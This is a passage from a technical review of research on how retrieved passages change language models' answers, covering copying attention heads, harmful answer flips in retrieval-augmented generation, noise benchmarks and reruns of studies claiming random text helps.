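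Related text can also help, and it raised the correct answer's average probability from 39% to 47%, partly by showing what kind of answer was needed. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B first predicted "love" and "football". After a sentence about people speaking Russian in Russia was added, it predicted "Spanish".

### Switching off the heads that copy

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads a switch that could set its output to zero. Testing every combination of switches would be impossible. They used differentiable masking, which treats each switch during the search as a probability of being on or off, so that ordinary training methods can adjust all the switches together. The search minimized

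(added word's logit − correct answer's logit) + a penalty for using more heads

and left the model's weights unchanged. They ran a separate search for each kind of fact and tested the result on examples that the search had not used.

For capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Across the 15 kinds of fact, the number ranged from 30 to 110. In one test, Niu and colleagues told the model that the capital of Germany was Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the possible next tokens. When the researchers turned off the 36 heads, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th.

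Over the whole test set for capitals, the added word's average rank among all tokens rose from 1,757th to 38th when it was in the prompt. With the heads turned off, it rose only from 1,707th to 1,290th. But the correct answer's average rank was 1.00 in every condition. Copying reduced the correct answer's lead from 10.8 logits to 7.7, which was not enough to change the answers. So although the experiment is good evidence that these heads copy words from the prompt, it is weak evidence that they make the model change correct answers to wrong ones.

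Switching the heads off did little damage to the model's general ability. Its average score on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. The effect on recall of other kinds of fact varied more. The accuracy of the model's first choice fell from 72% to 54.5% when it had to name the country a landmark is in, but rose from 37% to 60.3% when it had to name the language of a country. Niu and colleagues discount first-choice accuracy because some questions have several valid answers, and instead count the model as correct if the answer is among its top three or ten choices. That is reasonable for the color of an apple, but less reasonable for the location of a landmark, which usually has only one correct answer.

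The list of 36 heads could also change if the search were run again. When the team repeated the search for capitals five times, each run selected between 60 and 96 heads. Any two runs had 32% to 55% of their combined heads in common, compared with the 3% to 5% expected by chance. Several sets of heads can apparently serve much the same function.

### Whole sentences

A retrieved passage contains sentences, and most answers are longer than one token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much likelier a model becomes to repeat an entire sentence c from the prompt. They averaged the change in log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, over the sentence's n tokens:

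E = (1/n) × Σ [ log p(cᵢ | context, question, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) − log p(cᵢ | question, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) ]

The average over six models was 2.02, so each token became about 7.5 times as likely. This figure probably includes some ordinary pattern repetition as well as entrainment, since the first words of a sentence also cue the model to continue it as before.

They also let the models answer freely, which is closer to real use. The table shows accuracy on factual questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?". "Base" models are trained only to continue text, while "tuned" models are trained further to follow instructions.

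| Model | No added sentence | True sentence about something else | False sentence about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |

One short sentence was enough to make the base models get many answers wrong. The tuned models, which are closer to what people use, lost much less accuracy. A true but irrelevant sentence lowered their accuracy by at most 7 points, while a false one such as "Tokyo is part of France" lowered it by 12 to 24 points. These are net changes, so the number of correct answers that became wrong could be higher. Base Gemma's accuracy of 7.6% after a true sentence is so low that something other than copying,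 perhaps the prompt format, may be responsible.

### Are the same heads at work for every kind of fact?

Niu and colleagues concluded that each kind of fact has its own entrainment heads, with some overlap. A retrieved passage mixes many kinds of fact, so in practice nobody could search for a separate set of heads for each.

Later evidence suggests that different relations share a core set of attention heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" for 19 kinds of relation. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected 80 heads by searching across all 19 relations at once, then 80 for each relation separately. Of the 80 heads from the combined search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. The overlap was 79 of 80 in both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

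Switching off the heads found for one relation also helped on other relations, but less. It raised the correct answer's lead by 4.7 logits on the original relation, 3.2 on similar relations and 2.8 on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi included only cases in which the added fact had cut the lead by at least half a logit, so these gains don't cover prompts where it did little or no harm.

The shared heads in the mixed set were also safer to remove than the set for capitals. Without any added text, the unaltered model had the correct answer among its top three choices 82.9% of the time. Removing the mixed set left this at 84.1%, but removing the capitals set cut it to 72.2%. Removing the capitals set also cut the figure for questions about constellations from 85.6% to 41.7%. The search for capitals had evidently picked up heads that the model needs for ordinary recall, which makes Niu and colleagues'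 evidence of few side effects look weaker.

Liu and Chu reached a similar result with sentences. They selected the heads that at least half of their 16 searches had found, about 2–4% of each model's heads. Switching these off cut entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. A true but irrelevant sentence had lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads raised it only to 64.5%. The tuned models had lost less accuracy and regained most of what they lost, but in the base models, copying by these heads seems to explain only part of the loss.

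### Do larger models copy less?

Larger models resist false statements better, at least when the measure is a single token. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). A false statement about the subject of the question raised the wrong word by 9.7 logits in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. A random word showed the opposite trend, with its push growing from 0.8 to 2.0. Both trends roughly follow a power law:

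E(N) = a × Nᵇ

N is the number of parameters, and b is −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. A second model family, Pythia, showed the same pattern with smaller exponents.

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are both better and worse at handling context. The worse result, which involves random words, hardly matters for whether a model abandons a correct answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the correct answer's average lead over a random word fell from 10.4 logits to 8.2, so the random word still had almost no chance. False statements are the main danger, and they turned an average lead of 1.0 into a deficit of 5.5 in the smallest model. In the largest model, the correct answer kept a lead of 1.0, down from 2.1.

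Liu and Chu found a less encouraging trend for whole sentences in 20 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Entrainment generally fell with model size, but only slightly. On opinion questions, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in one about fifty times as large. For false factual sentences, it rose slightly with size. The two studies' measures differ, since a model can become more likely to repeat a whole false sentence without becoming more likely to give that sentence's last word as the answer. Neither study included a model close to the size of today's strongest.

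### One flip, step by step

Suppose someone asks which drug reverses an overdose of heparin, a blood thinner. The correct answer is protamine. The retriever returns a passage about warfarin, another blood thinner, which correctly states that vitamin K reverses warfarin's effect. The attention heads copy "vitamin K" from the passage and add 2 to its logit. This example is simplified so that each answer is a single token and no other logit changes.

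The table follows two models through this, with invented numbers. Each cell gives a log-probability and, in brackets, the probability.

| | Protamine | Vitamin K | Protamine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsure model**, closed-book | −0.69 (50%) | −1.61 (20%) | 0.92 |
| **Unsure model**, with passage | −1.52 (22%) | −0.43 (65%) | −1.08 |
| **Confident model**, closed-book | −0.03 (97%) | −5.30 (0.5%) | 5.27 |
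| **Confident model**, with passage | −0.06 (94%) | −3.33 (3.6%) | 3.27 |

The passage cuts protamine's lead over vitamin K by 2 in both models. In the unsure model, protamine led by only 0.92, so vitamin K overtakes it and the answer changes. In the confident model, protamine still leads by 3.27. Protamine's log-probability falls even though its logit doesn't change, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

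In general:

new lead = old lead + change in the right answer's logit − change in the wrong answer's logit

If the model always chooses the most likely token, its answer changes when the new lead drops below zero. If it chooses partly at random, even the confident model says vitamin K 3.6% of the time, up from 0.5%.

### Why topical passages mislead more than random ones

Copying helps explain this, even though it doesn't depend on relevance. In Niu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, copying raised a word's logit by about the same amount whether the word came from a related fact (4.1), came from an irrelevant fact (4.9) or was random (4.0). But the words started at different levels. "White" is already a possible color for a mango, so it began almost 6 logits above "Ottawa" or "Promotion" and ended up much closer to the correct answer. Topical passages tend to name candidates of the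 right type, such as another drug or date, which also fits the high distracting effect of the *One Piece* passage with the wrong air date.

Average logits don't show how many answers change, but Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, came close to counting harmful flips. They picked out trivia questions that a model had answered correctly closed-book and asked them again with one document in the prompt. These are their results for Gemma3-27B:

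| Version and document | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Base, random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Tuned, distracting | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
| Tuned, random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

In both the base and tuned versions, distracting documents led to more wrong answers than random ones, as the copying account predicts. Some of the base model's errors may be ordinary variation between runs. But copying can't explain the tuned model's abstentions. With a random document, it declined to answer almost every question, although it had answered all of them correctly without one. If an abstention counts as losing a correct answer, random documents did more harm here than distracting ones. The size of this loss depends on the model. With a random document, the tuned Llama 4 and Qwen3 models that Yeh and Li tested still answered 39% and 34%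 of the questions they had answered correctly without one.

The model's internal vectors may explain why random and distracting documents have such different effects. Yeh and Li compared the vectors at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer. In Llama 4, prompts with random documents formed a separate group by about the middle layers. Prompts with distracting documents stayed mixed with prompts that contained the answer until much later layers and never fully separated from them. In the base models, random documents hardly shifted the final vectors, so the shift toward abstaining seems to come mostly from instruction training.

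Attention may also play a part. *AttnComp* (2025) examined 16 heads in the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that they gave much more attention to the first token of the prompt when all the documents were random. Models often put attention on the first token when it isn't needed elsewhere, so these heads may have had less left for copying from the documents. This is only a hint, because *AttnComp* did not measure copying, and Niu and colleagues found that a single random word still got a full-sized boost.

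### The right answer can also lose support

Niu and colleagues found that irrelevant and random text lowered the correct answer's logit by about 1.2. Copying alone would not explain this drop, because it would raise the wrong word's logit and leave the correct answer's unchanged. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause in five open models, using irrelevant text that contained no competing answer.

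The researchers searched for attention heads that paid attention to the irrelevant text while adding less support for the correct answer than before. They called these intrusion heads and split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. The irrelevant text contributed its own words but had almost no direct effect on support for the correct answer. That support fell in the other part, because the question now contributed less. This is probably partly because attention shares add up to 1, so any attention a passage receives must come from elsewhere.

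None of the 20 strongest intrusion heads were entrainment heads. A passage can therefore shrink the right answer's lead both by raising the wrong answer's logit and by lowering the right answer's, and removing the entrainment heads would leave some of the damage. In the heparin example, if protamine also lost 1 logit, its lead in the confident model would fall to 2.27 instead of 3.27.

### Longer answers

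Most of this evidence concerns a single token predicted after a short prompt. *The Intrusion Pathway* also tests harder tasks. Kukreja and colleagues used only simple fact completion to choose about ten intrusion heads in each of four models. On the harder tasks, they blocked these heads from attending to the added context and measured how much of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text the models recovered.

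| Task | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| School mathematics with one irrelevant sentence | 58.5% |
| School mathematics with several irrelevant steps | 57.3% |
| Questions that combine two Wikipedia passages | 48.5% |
| Biomedical research questions with irrelevant abstracts | 63.3% |

Heads chosen on one-word answers would probably not help with multi-step mathematics unless the interference worked similarly there. But roughly 40–50% of the loss remained, and all four models were base models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The team recovered almost all of the loss, 97.6% on average, by replacing the last token's entire vector at one layer with its counterpart from a prompt without the irrelevant text. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the replacement vector already contains the result of processing the clean prompt.

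Copying can also do more harm in a long answer, because the model continues from what it has already written. If it copies the wrong drug name in its second sentence, that name can influence every later sentence, although further reasoning might lead the model to correct it. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the activity of heads that copy from the prompt rises and falls as the model writes, so the heads identified at the first word of an answer may not be the ones active later.

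Models that reason at length before answering might be better at resisting copying, or they might repeat the wrong candidate until it seems established. Liu and Chu switched off the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models they tested, so their experiments can't show which happens.

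## How often does retrieval turn a right answer into a wrong one?

In a realistic test of 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, adding search results made the answer worse on fewer than 20% of questions for every model, and on fewer than 10% for the best two. The harm depends mainly on whether any passage contains the answer. In a more controlled test, five models lost 7–13% of the score they achieved without retrieval when half the passages were useful, but 57–76% when none were.

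### Tests with ordinary search results

In a realistic test, Cao and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts from several passages) and ASQA (whose answers have several parts). For each question, they searched 20 million Wikipedia passages, once with BM25 and once with a dense retriever. They gave the models 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 passages, in ranked, reversed or random order. They also instructed the models to use their own knowledge if the passages lacked the answer, and not to abstain. A model that lost a right answer should therefore usually have given a wrong one rather than refused.

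The team measured whether passages make answers worse, whether adding more passages makes them worse, and whether the order of the passages matters. Let f(q, k, o) be the score on question q with k passages in order o, and let f(q, 0) be the closed-book score, with no passages. 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

No-degradation rate = average over q, k and o of 1[ f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0) ]

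Size robustness = average over q, o and every k above 5 of 1[ f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, j, o) for every tested j < k ]

Order robustness = average over q and k of (1 − 2σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score across the three orders. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 5, 10, 50, 75 and 100 passages but wrongly with 25. It fails one of the five comparisons, so its size robustness on that question is 80%. If a model answers correctly in two of the three orders, σ is 0.47 and its order robustness is only 6%. Order robustness is therefore close to the share of cases in which the order makes no difference. A model that got every question wrong would score 100% on all three measures, so these measures mean little without the model's accuracy.

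All 11 models scored above 80% on every robustness measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as those two but less robust. The others were four Llama 3 models, two Command models and two Mistral models. Mistral-Large did worse with passages than without them on about 14% of questions. If it had always done at least as well with passages as without them, its accuracy would have been about 12 points higher. If it got 70% of questions right without passages, for example, its harmful flip rate would be 20% (14/70).

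For most models, accuracy generally rose with the number of passages, probably because a longer list is more likely to contain the answer. But each increase also led models to get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly with fewer passages. Ning saw similar reversals when enlarging a document collection. The same twelve answers changed in two successive enlargements, and six of them returned to the original.

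Passage order made little difference to overall accuracy. All the models except GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top-ranked passage last, next to the question. Cao and colleagues found that picking the best answer from the three orders would have raised accuracy considerably. Some of that gain is probably luck, since the best of several attempts beats a single attempt even when the differences are random. The team ran each setup only once, with the models always producing the most likely next word, so they could not measure how much of the variation was random.

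### Why stronger models have more to lose

A model can lose only answers it already has right, and passages can repair only answers it has wrong. If a is the closed-book accuracy, h the harmful flip rate and g the share of wrong answers that passages repair, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × g − a × h

Suppose passages repair 20% of wrong answers and spoil 5% of right ones.

| Closed-book accuracy | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
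|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 |

The same passages help the weakest model and harm the strongest. Retrieval breaks even when a model's accuracy without it is g / (g + h), where g is the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Here, the break-even accuracy is 80%. Cao and colleagues therefore warn developers to be careful about adding retrieval to models that already know a lot.

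An experiment on the stored memories of web-browsing agents illustrates this arithmetic with real data. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, the same questions with and without one stored web page. Four other pages stayed in the prompt both times, so the baseline was not quite closed-book. When the researchers paired pages with questions at random, the added page turned 14.5% of the right answers wrong and 11.8% of the wrong ones right. Accuracy still rose by about 6 points, because the model got only 20.5% of the answers right without the added page. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% would have lost about 9 points. However, irrelevant pages might mislead a stronger model less often, and the questions it still got wrong would be harder to correct.

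The 14.5% may also include answers that any added text would have changed. In about 10% of cases, moving the page to another position in the prompt changed whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. A day later, Yang and colleagues repeated 1,124 requests that did not include the page, and the score changed on 82 of them, so they compared only answers from the same session, in which repeated requests agreed.

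### How harm grows as useful passages disappear

Ordinary search results mix good and bad passages in unknown proportions. In *Magic Mushroom*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the mix by giving models ten passages for each question and varying how many contained the answer. The other passages were a random mixture of four kinds of noise, and about a third of them stated a false answer.

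The researchers reported how many points each model gained, how many it lost to wrong answers and how many it lost to abstentions, relative to its closed-book score. Adding the two losses and dividing by the closed-book score gives the share of that score the model lost. This share is close to the harmful flip rate but not identical, because the marking allowed partial credit. The table covers 1,584 questions that each need only one passage. The closed-book scores for the two DeepSeek models are derived from the other reported figures.

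| Model | Closed-book score | Lost, 10 of 10 useful | Lost, 5 of 10 useful | Lost, 1 of 10 useful | Lost, none useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 7% | 13% | 36% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 | 7% | 9% | 23% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 41.2 | 6% | 8% | 25% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.6 | 6% | 7% | 21% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5 | 4% | 8% | 28% | 74% |

The models lost 4–7% of their score even when every passage contained the answer. Some of this loss is probably random variation or strict marking. Replacing half of the useful passages with noise lowered the four larger models' scores by only another 1–3.5 percentage points.

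Zhang and colleagues' figures show the steepest fall when the last useful passage disappears, although their paper describes a collapse once more than half of the passages are noise. DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.5 with five useful passages, 61.9 with one and 17.5 with none. Retrieval can therefore still work when many passages are noise, as long as one contains the answer.

The losses when no passage was useful are probably higher than they would be in a well-designed system. The models were instructed to answer from the documents, whereas Cao and colleagues instructed theirs to fall back on their own knowledge. Many of the losses were abstentions rather than wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, lost about as much of its score as DeepSeek-V3, but two thirds of R1's loss came from abstentions, compared with 40% of V3's, so R1 gave fewer wrong answers.

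The figures also show that a stronger model has less to gain from retrieval. With five useful passages, Llama-3.1-8B gained 42 points and lost 5, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 27.5 and lost 4.5. Beyond a certain size, models may not differ much in how well they tolerate noise. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Daniel Caldas Velasquez and de Souza, 2025) found that open models of about 70 billion parameters did as well as leading closed ones on a noisy news benchmark.

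Zhang and colleagues also tested each kind of noise separately, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Passages with a false answer, which they call "distracting" and this report calls misleading, did the most damage, and random passages did the least. Without misleading passages, accuracy held up until about 90% of the passages were noise. The paper's example of a system that scored only 40.6 with a single misleading passage in ten is weaker than it looks, because that system scored just 41.5 with no noise.

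The HotpotQA half of the benchmark is less reliable. Llama-3.1-70B scored 47.7 on it closed-book and 65.9 with passages that were supposedly all noise, so many of those passages must have contained useful information. The instructions for writing misleading HotpotQA passages called for changes to important words but did not require removing the answer.

### Losing a useful passage

Changing the retriever can also make a model lose correct answers, even when the new retriever is better overall. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25 with each of three neural retrievers on 7,405 HotpotQA questions and compared the top ten passages. BM25 found at least one relevant passage for 6,484 questions. Each neural retriever did so for more than 7,000, but found none for 125 to 156 of the questions on which BM25 had succeeded.

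They then gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both sets of passages for these questions. As a control, they did the same for an equal number of questions for which both retrievers had found a relevant passage.

| New retriever | Questions that lost their relevant passage | Answered correctly with BM25's passages | Of these, wrong with the new passages | Control: right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
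| BGE-large | 143 | 24 | 24 | 9 of 29 |
| E5-large | 156 | 35 | 33 | 2 of 44 |
| SPLADE | 125 | 20 | 19 | 9 of 32 |

When the model lost the relevant passage, it had usually already answered wrongly with BM25's passages, so there was no right answer to change. When it had answered correctly, losing the passage almost always made its answer wrong. This happened on only 0.3–0.5% of all 6,484 questions. A better model would have answered more questions correctly with BM25's passages, so more of its answers could have become wrong.

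These don't count as harmful flips in this report, because Irankhah and Arif never asked the questions closed-book. The model answered correctly with a useful passage in the prompt and incorrectly once that passage was gone, but it may never have been able to answer without retrieved passages. The experiment also can't separate the effect of losing the useful passage from any harm done by its replacements.

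In the control group, 20 of 105 right answers became wrong even though both lists contained a relevant passage. Differences in the other passages may have caused this, but some of these questions may also have lost evidence, because HotpotQA questions usually need two passages and the study counted one as enough. When Irankhah and Arif required all of the relevant passages, the new retrievers failed on 12–17% of BM25's successes instead of about 2%.

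### Topical documents against random ones

Longer prompts are harder for models to read, so a drop in accuracy after adding documents may have little to do with their content. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of length from that of topic. Each model answered 270 questions about long documents, given either the source document alone or the source with two or four others. The added documents either covered the same topic without containing the answer or were the same-topic documents chosen for other questions. Both kinds were 10 to 40 pages long.

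| Model | Source alone | + 2 topical | + 2 random | + 4 topical | + 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Topical documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3 to 4 points more than random ones did, a statistically significant difference when the results for two and four documents were pooled (p = 0.016). For the other two models, which type lowered the score more depended on the number of documents. The topical documents were also longer, by about 11% in characters with two documents and 6% with four, which may account for part of the small gap.

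Except for the 6.2 points that grok-4.3 lost with four topical documents, these losses are smaller than the 6 to 11.5 points that older models lost with a single hard distractor in the experiment by Amiraz and colleagues. Newer models may resist distractors better, but the tests also differ. Amiraz and colleagues chose passages they already knew to be distracting, while Luo and colleagues chose documents by topic. The losses in both experiments are not harmful flips, because the baseline prompt already contains the right document.

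### Do reasoning models resist better?

Studies of newer models mostly report net accuracy, and none covered here includes the strongest models of late 2026. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 that reason before they answer. They added a random document, an unrelated chat or a "hard negative", which is a text that another model wrote to resemble useful material for the question.

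Two of the tests come close to a closed-book comparison because their original questions include no documents. These are GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Model and test | Nothing added | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
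| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.2 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, AIME | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

These net losses give a minimum for the harmful flip rate. On GPQA, adding a random document made Gemini 2.5 Pro get at least about 15% (12.4/84.4) of the questions it had solved without the document wrong. The minimum for gpt-oss-120b was about 4%, so reasoning did not fully protect either model.

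The effect of hard negatives varied so widely between models that it is risky to predict one model's behavior from another's. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that require several documents, hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84 to 33 but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77 to 72.4.

The drop of "up to 80%" that Lee and colleagues report in their abstract is for an 8-billion-parameter model. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 38%. Both are relative drops in a harmonic mean over 11 tests, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The smaller model scored 0.8 on one test of tool use. With an ordinary average, its drop would be about 45%.

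Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy in the noisy tests was lower when the models reasoned for longer. This suggests that extra reasoning doesn't reliably protect against noise, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes errors, because harder questions tend to require more of it.

### Agents that search repeatedly

A search agent can look up more evidence when its first results are poor, which should help it detect mistakes, but it can also carry an early mistake into later searches. When Lee and colleagues gave their reasoning models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, the agents did better than the plain models on clean inputs but worse with all three kinds of noise. The researchers suggest that the agents treated their tools' output as correct and built further steps on it.

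A single misleading document can make a research agent much less accurate. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives agents tasks with the truthful records still available, but adds one plausible document that states a conflicting answer. This lowered the accuracy of an agent running on GPT-5.4 by 48 points. Agents that adopted the false answer searched for less time and looked at fewer records, which suggests that they stopped checking once they found a direct answer. The test measures vulnerability to a deliberately misleading document, so it doesn't show how often agents fail with ordinary search results.

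Agents may resist false documents better when they already know the answer. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tools of 12 systems with a language model that wrote one document for each search. They could make these documents irrelevant, false or visibly untrustworthy. The systems ran on gpt-5-nano, gpt-5-mini and several open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Even when every document was false, the systems answered many HotpotQA questions correctly from what they had learned in training. But several of the open systems gave confident answers based on visibly untrustworthy documents.

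Rousseau and colleagues also give a score to agents that decline to answer. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Abstaining, or running out of permitted searches, scores 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of documents that are trustworthy, relevant and factually correct. If all the documents are relevant and look trustworthy but half are false, abstaining scores 0.5. If all are false, it scores 1, the same as a correct answer. This sensibly rewards caution, but it can hide a harmful flip, since an agent that knew the answer but abstained because of the false documents would also get full marks.

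## Can irrelevant text help, and how much of the effect comes from the test?

Irrelevant text probably doesn't help in general. A 2024 experiment found that random passages could raise a model's accuracy, but a 2026 rerun traced most of the gain to a restrictive prompt and a very low limit on answer length. Similar test flaws can also exaggerate the harm from retrieval, as they did in a study of medical questions.

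### Random passages that seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues gave four small models a gold passage for each of 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, then added either distracting or random passages. They instructed the models to answer in at most five tokens, or with NO-RES if no document contained the answer, and cut off every output after 15 tokens. They sent the prompt as plain text, without the markers that normally surround a user's message to a chat model. To save memory, they compressed the models' weights to 4 bits each. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted phrases.

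The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 7B with the gold passage placed last, next to the question.

| Passages added | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Distracting passages clearly lowered accuracy, but random ones had mixed effects. Adding one random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 8 points. Accuracy rose clearly above its starting level only with 12 or more random passages, and by about 2 points at best. When the gold passage came first, far from the question, random passages always lowered Llama 2's accuracy. With four random passages next to the gold one, MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3%, while Falcon's fell from 43.3% to 39.5%.

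The widely quoted gain of 35% comes from a more realistic test, in which the prompt contained whatever the search returned. *Rethinking Relevance* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), a short version of the paper, reports that Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved passages and 25.3% with 15 random ones added, a gain of 6.6 points, or 35% of the starting score. The full paper reports that Reddit posts worked better than random Wikipedia passages, at 27.9%, and that strings of random words reached 26.3%.

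Llama 2's starting score was low given the passages it received. For 47.8% of the questions, at least one of the four retrieved passages contained an accepted answer, so the model must have failed on at least three in five of those. A passage can contain a matching phrase without answering the question, but the gap suggests that something besides missing information lowered the score.

Cuconasu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the entropy of the model's attention:

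H = −Σ αₚ log αₚ

Attention entropy is 0 when one token gets all the attention and highest when every token gets the same share. Earlier research had linked very low entropy to degenerate output, and random passages roughly tripled entropy. The team offered this only as a possible lead. A longer prompt gives attention more tokens to spread over, so entropy would tend to rise whether or not that helped the model.

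### Is some noise "beneficial"?

In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) classed three kinds of noise as beneficial: off-topic passages, passages with web links or code mixed in, and meaningless strings of words. Their benchmark, NoiserBench, uses multiple-choice questions with one right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". Over seven datasets, adding meaningless strings alongside a gold passage raised the average score of Llama 3 8B by 3.3 points and that of Qwen2 7B by 1.7. Passages supporting a false answer cut the two models' scores by 41 and 52.5 points, to below what they scored without any passages, even though the gold passage was still in the prompt.

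The evidence for a benefit is weaker across all eight models the team compared on news questions. Meaningless strings raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 79.6%, but nearly three quarters of that gain came from Llama 2 13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models gained 2.3 points on average. The questions had four options and the prompt contained the answer, so a score of 29.3% looks more like trouble with the answer format than a failure to find the answer.

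Off-topic passages lowered the average to 62.3% on these questions, so the label "beneficial" doesn't fit them here. Vicuna 13B lost 28 points. Links and code raised all eight scores, but Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT insert them into the gold passage and gave it the question and the answer, so ChatGPT may have made the answer easier to find.

Wu and colleagues suggest that beneficial noise leads to clearer reasoning, more standard answer formats and greater confidence. But when they compared outputs by hand, the format was better with noise in 26 of 100 cases and better without it in 23, a difference too small to explain much of the benefit.

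In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) found no benefit from adding irrelevant text. They ranked passages by similarity to the question, divided the ranking into ten parts and added five passages from each part in turn. None raised Mistral 7B's accuracy above the 50.7% it reached with gold passages alone. Close matches lowered it to 49.9% and somewhat more distant ones to 49.2%. Both drops are within the margin of error, and the close matches weren't clearly more harmful than the more distant ones.

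Llama 2 7B also scored higher in Leto and colleagues' study than in Cuconasu and colleagues' original experiment. It answered 80.9% of Natural Questions items correctly with gold passages, compared with 56.4% in the original, and 36.4% closed-book, compared with 11.2%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different versions of the dataset, but the original closed-book score may be too low. That would affect the count of flips by hiding correct answers that passages could spoil.

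*More Documents, Same Length*, a 2025 study, varied the number of documents while keeping prompt length fixed. Topical and random passages had different effects, and the larger models improved as the number of random documents rose. This suggests that prompt length alone doesn't explain the harm from topical passages.

### The 2026 rerun

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, first repeated the 2024 experiments with the original settings and got nearly the same results. Llama 2 scored 56.5% with the gold passage alone and 58.7% with 14 random passages added. In the realistic test, 15 random passages raised the model's score from 18.7% to 26.1%.

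They then changed the settings step by step, using uncompressed models and only the test with a gold passage next to the question. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Setting | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, + 14 random | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, + 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat formatting | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
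| Limit of 100 tokens | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| New instruction | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

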